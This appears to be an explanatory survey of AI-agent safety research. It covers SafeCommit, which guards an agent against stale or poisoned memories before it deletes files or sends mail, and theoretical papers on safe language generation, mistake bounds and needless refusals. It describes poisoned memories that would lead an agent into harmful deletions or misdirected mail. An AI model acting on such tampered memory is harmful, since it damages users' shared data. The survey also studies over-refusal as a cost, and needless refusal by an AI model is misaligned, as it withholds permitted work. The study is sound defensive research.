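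Suppose someone asks an agent to delete temporary files and send a note that the job is done. The agent remembers that a certain folder is disposable and that the note should go to a certain address. At least three *worlds* are plausible. In one, both memories are correct. In another, the folder now contains shared results, so deleting it would be harmful. In a third, someone has replaced the address, so sending the note would be harmful. An access rule might permit both actions because the agent has permission to delete files and send mail.

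SafeCommit scores each world by how poorly it fits the evidence and discards worlds that score above a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal calibration, so that the true world is kept with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

1. If some action is safe in every remaining world, take it.
2. Otherwise, choose a harmless check that is likely to eliminate the worlds blocking an action, such as looking up who owns the folder.
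3. If no check is worth its cost or the budget runs out, refuse and fall back on waiting, asking for approval or doing nothing.

An unsafe action can occur only if the true world was discarded or never proposed. If the probability that it was discarded is at most $\alpha$ and the probability that it was never proposed is $\beta$, the chance of an unsafe action is at most $\alpha+\beta$.

Akewar and Ranjan tested this on simulated episodes with memories that were stale, conflicting, poisoned or no longer authorized. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, the results depended heavily on whether the agent could make checks.

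| Checks allowed | Unsafe actions | Task success | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% |

One targeted check therefore removed almost all the refusals without making the agent noticeably less safe. With up to two checks, the agent acted unsafely in 0.6 percent of episodes at a target of 1 percent, 2.6 percent at 5 percent and 4.8 percent at 10 percent.

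Much of the benefit comes from making any check at all. An agent that assumed, without checking, that the most plausible world was the real one acted unsafely in 41.2 percent of episodes. An agent that made one random check and then acted on its best guess acted unsafely in 4.8 percent and succeeded in 95.2 percent. SafeCommit's certificates and better-chosen checks roughly halved the remaining unsafe actions.

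The unsafe rates are also shares of all episodes, including those in which the agent refused. Without checks, the agent acted in 47.2 percent of episodes, so about 5.3 percent of its actions were unsafe. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits unsafe actions per episode, but a user who sees only completed actions might expect a rate below 5 percent.

The benchmark is very small and involves no language model. Each episode has three to six worlds and three possible actions, every check gives a correct yes/no answer, and the researchers specified by hand which actions are safe in which world. The results show that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold. They don't show that a real agent could list the relevant worlds from messy records, or that the rates would hold against an attacker who adapts to the filter. In the main tests, the true world was always on the list. When the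 researchers left it out in about 10 percent of episodes, unsafe actions rose to 10.1 percent. The agent still never fell back, because it could always find an action that was safe in every world remaining on its list.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so the risk adds up over a long task. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions. Keeping the total at 1 percent over 100 actions would limit each action to a risk of 0.01 percent, and calibrating to that level would take at least 9,999 cases in which someone knows the true world.

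## Generating text while avoiding a harmful set

The filters for language-model agents enforce hand-written rules. A text generator could instead learn from examples which strings are valid and which are harmful. Theorists study this in a very general model, where a *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced the basic version of the problem, which has no harmful strings. An adversary secretly picks a true language $K$ from a numbered list of candidates $L_1, L_2, \dots$, which may be infinite. It reveals the strings of $K$ one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string. The learner *generates in the limit* if, after some finite time, every string it outputs belongs to $K$ and is new. It can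 check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but it gets no feedback on its outputs.

### Why generating is easier than identifying

In an older problem, which Mark Gold formulated in 1967, the learner must name $K$. Suppose the candidates are "all integers" and, for each $n$, "all integers from $-n$ upward". The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward", which it must eventually do because that might be the truth. The adversary then reveals $-1$ and continues upward until the learner guesses "from $-1$ upward", and so on. If this never ends, the adversary has listed every integer, so the truth was "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

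Generating is easy in this example, because any positive integer that hasn't appeared yet is a correct output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidates. At step $t$, their learner considers the first $t$ candidates and keeps those that contain every string seen so far. A remaining candidate is *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining candidate before it on the list. The learner outputs a new string from the last critical candidate.

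Only finitely many candidates come before $K$. Any that lacks a string of $K$ drops out when that string appears, so eventually all those that remain contain $K$, which makes $K$ critical. From then on, the last critical candidate is either $K$ or a later one that lies inside $K$, so every output is valid. (No program can compare infinite sets directly, so the actual algorithm compares longer and longer finite portions of them.)

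### Adding a harmful language

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) add a harmful language $H$, which the adversary picks from a second list. Each string now arrives with a label, "valid" if it comes from $K$ or "harmful" if it comes from $H$. A string in both languages may appear as valid long before it appears as harmful.

The safe language is $K\setminus H$, the strings that are valid and not harmful. If it is infinite, the learner must eventually output only new strings from it. If it is finite or empty, the learner must eventually output only a refusal symbol, $\bot$. A learner that always refuses never outputs anything harmful, but it fails when the safe language is infinite, so the impossibility results concern safety and usefulness together.

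The paper first shows that no learner can always identify the safe language. In its example, $K$ is all the integers. $H$ contains zero, the positive even numbers, and either no negative numbers, those from $-1$ down to some limit, or all of them. The adversary begins as if no negative number were harmful. When the learner guesses the matching safe language, the adversary labels $-1$ harmful, which makes the guess wrong. It responds to each later correct guess by labeling the next negative number harmful. If at some point the learner makes no more correct guesses, it is wrong from then on. Otherwise, every negative number is eventually labeled harmful, so the safe language is the positive odd numbers, and the learner has guessed something else infinitely often. Harmful examples don't prevent this, because a string that has appeared as valid may still turn out to be harmful.

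A learner could still generate safely in this example by outputting only positive odd numbers, so ruling out safe generation takes a further argument.

### From safe generation to identification

Anastasopoulos and colleagues suppose that a perfect safe generator exists and use it to solve the identification problem. To compare two candidates $A$ and $B$, they run the generator with $A$ as the valid language and $B$ as the harmful one. If it outputs a string in $A$ but not in $B$, then $B$ doesn't contain $A$. If it refuses, they conclude that $B$ does contain $A$, setting aside pairs that differ by only finitely many strings. They then sort the candidates that fit the data, placing each before any larger one that contains it, and guess the first. Candidates that lack a string of $K$ eventually drop out, and the rest contain $K$, so $K$ should come first. Since identification is impossible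 in general, a perfect safe generator would be impossible too.

The last step of this reduction can fail when the list is infinite. Each wrong candidate eventually drops out, but there may be no time by which all of them have. Suppose $K$ is the set of all integers and the other candidates are the sets of integers from $-n$ upward, one for each $n$. However much data the learner has, some smaller candidate still fits, and the sorting can put it ahead of $K$ every time. So knowing exactly which candidates contain which is not enough to identify $K$.

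Safe generation is still impossible in general, as the paper also shows by a direct argument. In a simplified version, the learner knows that $K$ is all the positive integers. $H$ contains all the even numbers, plus either every odd number or only the odd numbers up to some unknown limit. The adversary begins by labeling only even numbers harmful. The learner must eventually output an odd number, since all the odd numbers may be safe. Suppose it outputs 7. The adversary then labels 1, 3, 5 and 7 harmful, waits for a larger odd number, and repeats the process. If the learner refuses from some point on, it fails, because infinitely many safe numbers remain. If it keeps answering, every number is eventually labeled harmful, so it should have refused.

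This learner knows $K$, and it knows for each possible $H$ whether any safe numbers exist. It fails because it can't tell which $H$ is the true one.

### When safe generation is possible

Being able to identify both languages isn't enough either. Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that the learner may still be unable to tell whether any safe string exists, because no program can decide for every pair of infinite sets whether one contains the other. They give three conditions under which safe generation is possible:

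- The learner can identify both languages, and an oracle tells it whether any string is in one and not in the other.
- Every possible pair of $K$ and $H$ leaves infinitely many safe strings.
- Only finitely many valid strings are harmful, even if $H$ itself is infinite.

Under the second condition, the learner never needs to refuse. It generates strings that are in the smallest plausible valid language but not in the largest plausible harmful one. Eventually the first language lies inside the true $K$ and the second contains the true $H$, so every such string is safe. The condition guarantees that there is always a new string of this kind to generate.

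Without that guarantee, the same caution can cause needless refusals, because the largest plausible $H$ may cover all of the smallest plausible $K$ even when safe strings exist. Anastasopoulos and colleagues draw the practical lesson that an overly broad definition of harm can make the task impossible.

The third condition works for a simpler reason. The adversary must eventually reveal every string that is both valid and harmful. If there are finitely many, they will all have appeared by some point. An ordinary generator never repeats a string it has seen, so after that point it cannot output any of them.

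### What the impossibility means in practice

Learning in the limit allows any finite number of early errors. Even so, for every learner there is some pair of languages, and some order of examples, for which it keeps making errors no matter how many examples it sees. These errors may be harmful outputs or needless refusals.

The theorem implies much less about any particular system. The adversary can choose the languages and the order of examples to defeat one specific learner, whereas a real model trains on a particular distribution of text. The harmful set may also be simple and easy to avoid, as in Anastasopoulos and colleagues' example of all strings that contain the word "bomb".

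The positive result for ordinary generation is equally far from practical use. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) shows that generation can require an infeasible number of examples even for regular languages, which a machine with fixed memory can recognize.

### Counting mistakes instead of waiting for the last one

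A guarantee that mistakes eventually stop doesn't limit how many happen before then. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) bounds the total number. For a finite list of $N$ candidates, its learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, so at most 19 for a million candidates.

Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. In every round, the learner outputs the new string with the most support, meaning the greatest total weight of candidates that contain it. When the adversary reveals its own string, the learner drops every candidate that lacks that string, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the learner's string. The weight added can't exceed the weight dropped, because the learner's string had at least as much support as the adversary's. The total therefore never rises above $N$. The weight of the true language doubles with every mistake,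 so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

That is far fewer refusals than an error-free classifier may need for a class of the same size, because the generator is allowed to make mistakes and can choose which string to output.

For an infinite list of languages, Kleinberg and colleagues limit mistakes on the $i$-th language to about $\log i$, but the last mistake may come later than with earlier algorithms. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) works out this trade-off exactly for one family of languages, with computer-checked proofs. Language $i$ contains the first $i$ of a series of finite blocks, plus an infinite part of its own. When the examples so far fill exactly the first $k$ blocks, the generator must guess whether the language includes the next block. Suppose the true language has ten blocks, of sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. A generator that always guesses there is another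 block makes at most one mistake, but may need 1,024 examples before all its later outputs are certain to be valid. One that always guesses there isn't needs only 512, but may make nine mistakes.

A guarantee in the limit can also provide no assurance at any particular time. In *No-Regret Language Generation*, Li, Raman and Tewari (2026) consider languages that each omit only finitely many strings. A learner can generate from all of them in the limit, yet after any $T$ rounds, some language that fits the examples contains none of the learner's outputs. They therefore seek one bound on mistakes that holds for every language that fits the examples. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, there is such a bound, of order $d\log(1+T/d)$. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, that is about 170 mistakes, ignoring constants.

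### Allowing a small rate of errors forever

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow infinitely many mistakes as long as their long-run share of rounds is at most $\beta$. They prove that for every $\beta$ above zero, some collection of languages allows generation at that mistake rate but no lower. For another collection, an adversary can prevent a given learner from ever producing a valid string. All these collections are uncountable, since every countable collection allows generation with finitely many mistakes.

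This relaxation doesn't make safe generation possible. In the odd-number example, the adversary can wait until the learner has answered in at least half of the rounds so far before labeling more numbers harmful. If the learner never reaches that point, it wrongly refuses more than half the time. If it reaches that point again and again, every number is harmful, and its error rate keeps returning to at least half.

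Even a small permitted rate of harmful outputs may be too high. All these papers count invalid strings as mistakes, but an ungrammatical sentence does much less damage than working instructions for a weapon.

### Staying valid by saying little

A generator can also avoid errors by restricting itself to a narrow range of outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may draw from ever smaller parts of $K$. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether a generator could instead eventually cover all the unseen strings of $K$ without producing invalid ones. It proves that for most collections this is impossible for a large class of generators, including those that predict one token at a time. The examples in this result come at random from a fixed distribution, so replacing the adversary with random sampling doesn't always make a problem solvable.

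Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner can achieve both validity and full breadth for any countable collection if it also sees negative examples, which are strings from outside $K$ labeled as such. They suggest that feedback after a model's initial training could serve the same purpose. The harmful examples in safe generation are less informative, because a "valid" label doesn't establish whether a string is safe.

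Partial breadth is easier to achieve than full breadth. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), a generator for any countable collection of languages can eventually produce only valid strings and still cover half of the true language, measured along a fixed ranking of its strings. No generator can guarantee more in general, because it cannot reuse strings the adversary has already presented, and the adversary can present about half of the language's strings first.

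Covering half of the language can still leave large gaps, such as a topic on which the generator produces almost no strings. Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure the share covered within every sufficiently large region. For some collections of candidate languages, the best guaranteed share is zero. If strings vary along two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one candidate language may have to do worse for another. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that allowing infinitely many but increasingly rare mistakes can increase coverage when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of the language.

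Safe generation probably makes the loss of breadth worse. The learner that succeeds when safe strings never run out generates only strings that are in the smallest plausible valid language and outside the largest plausible harmful one, which leaves it the fewest strings to choose from. Its theorem does not guarantee that it covers any minimum share of the safe language.
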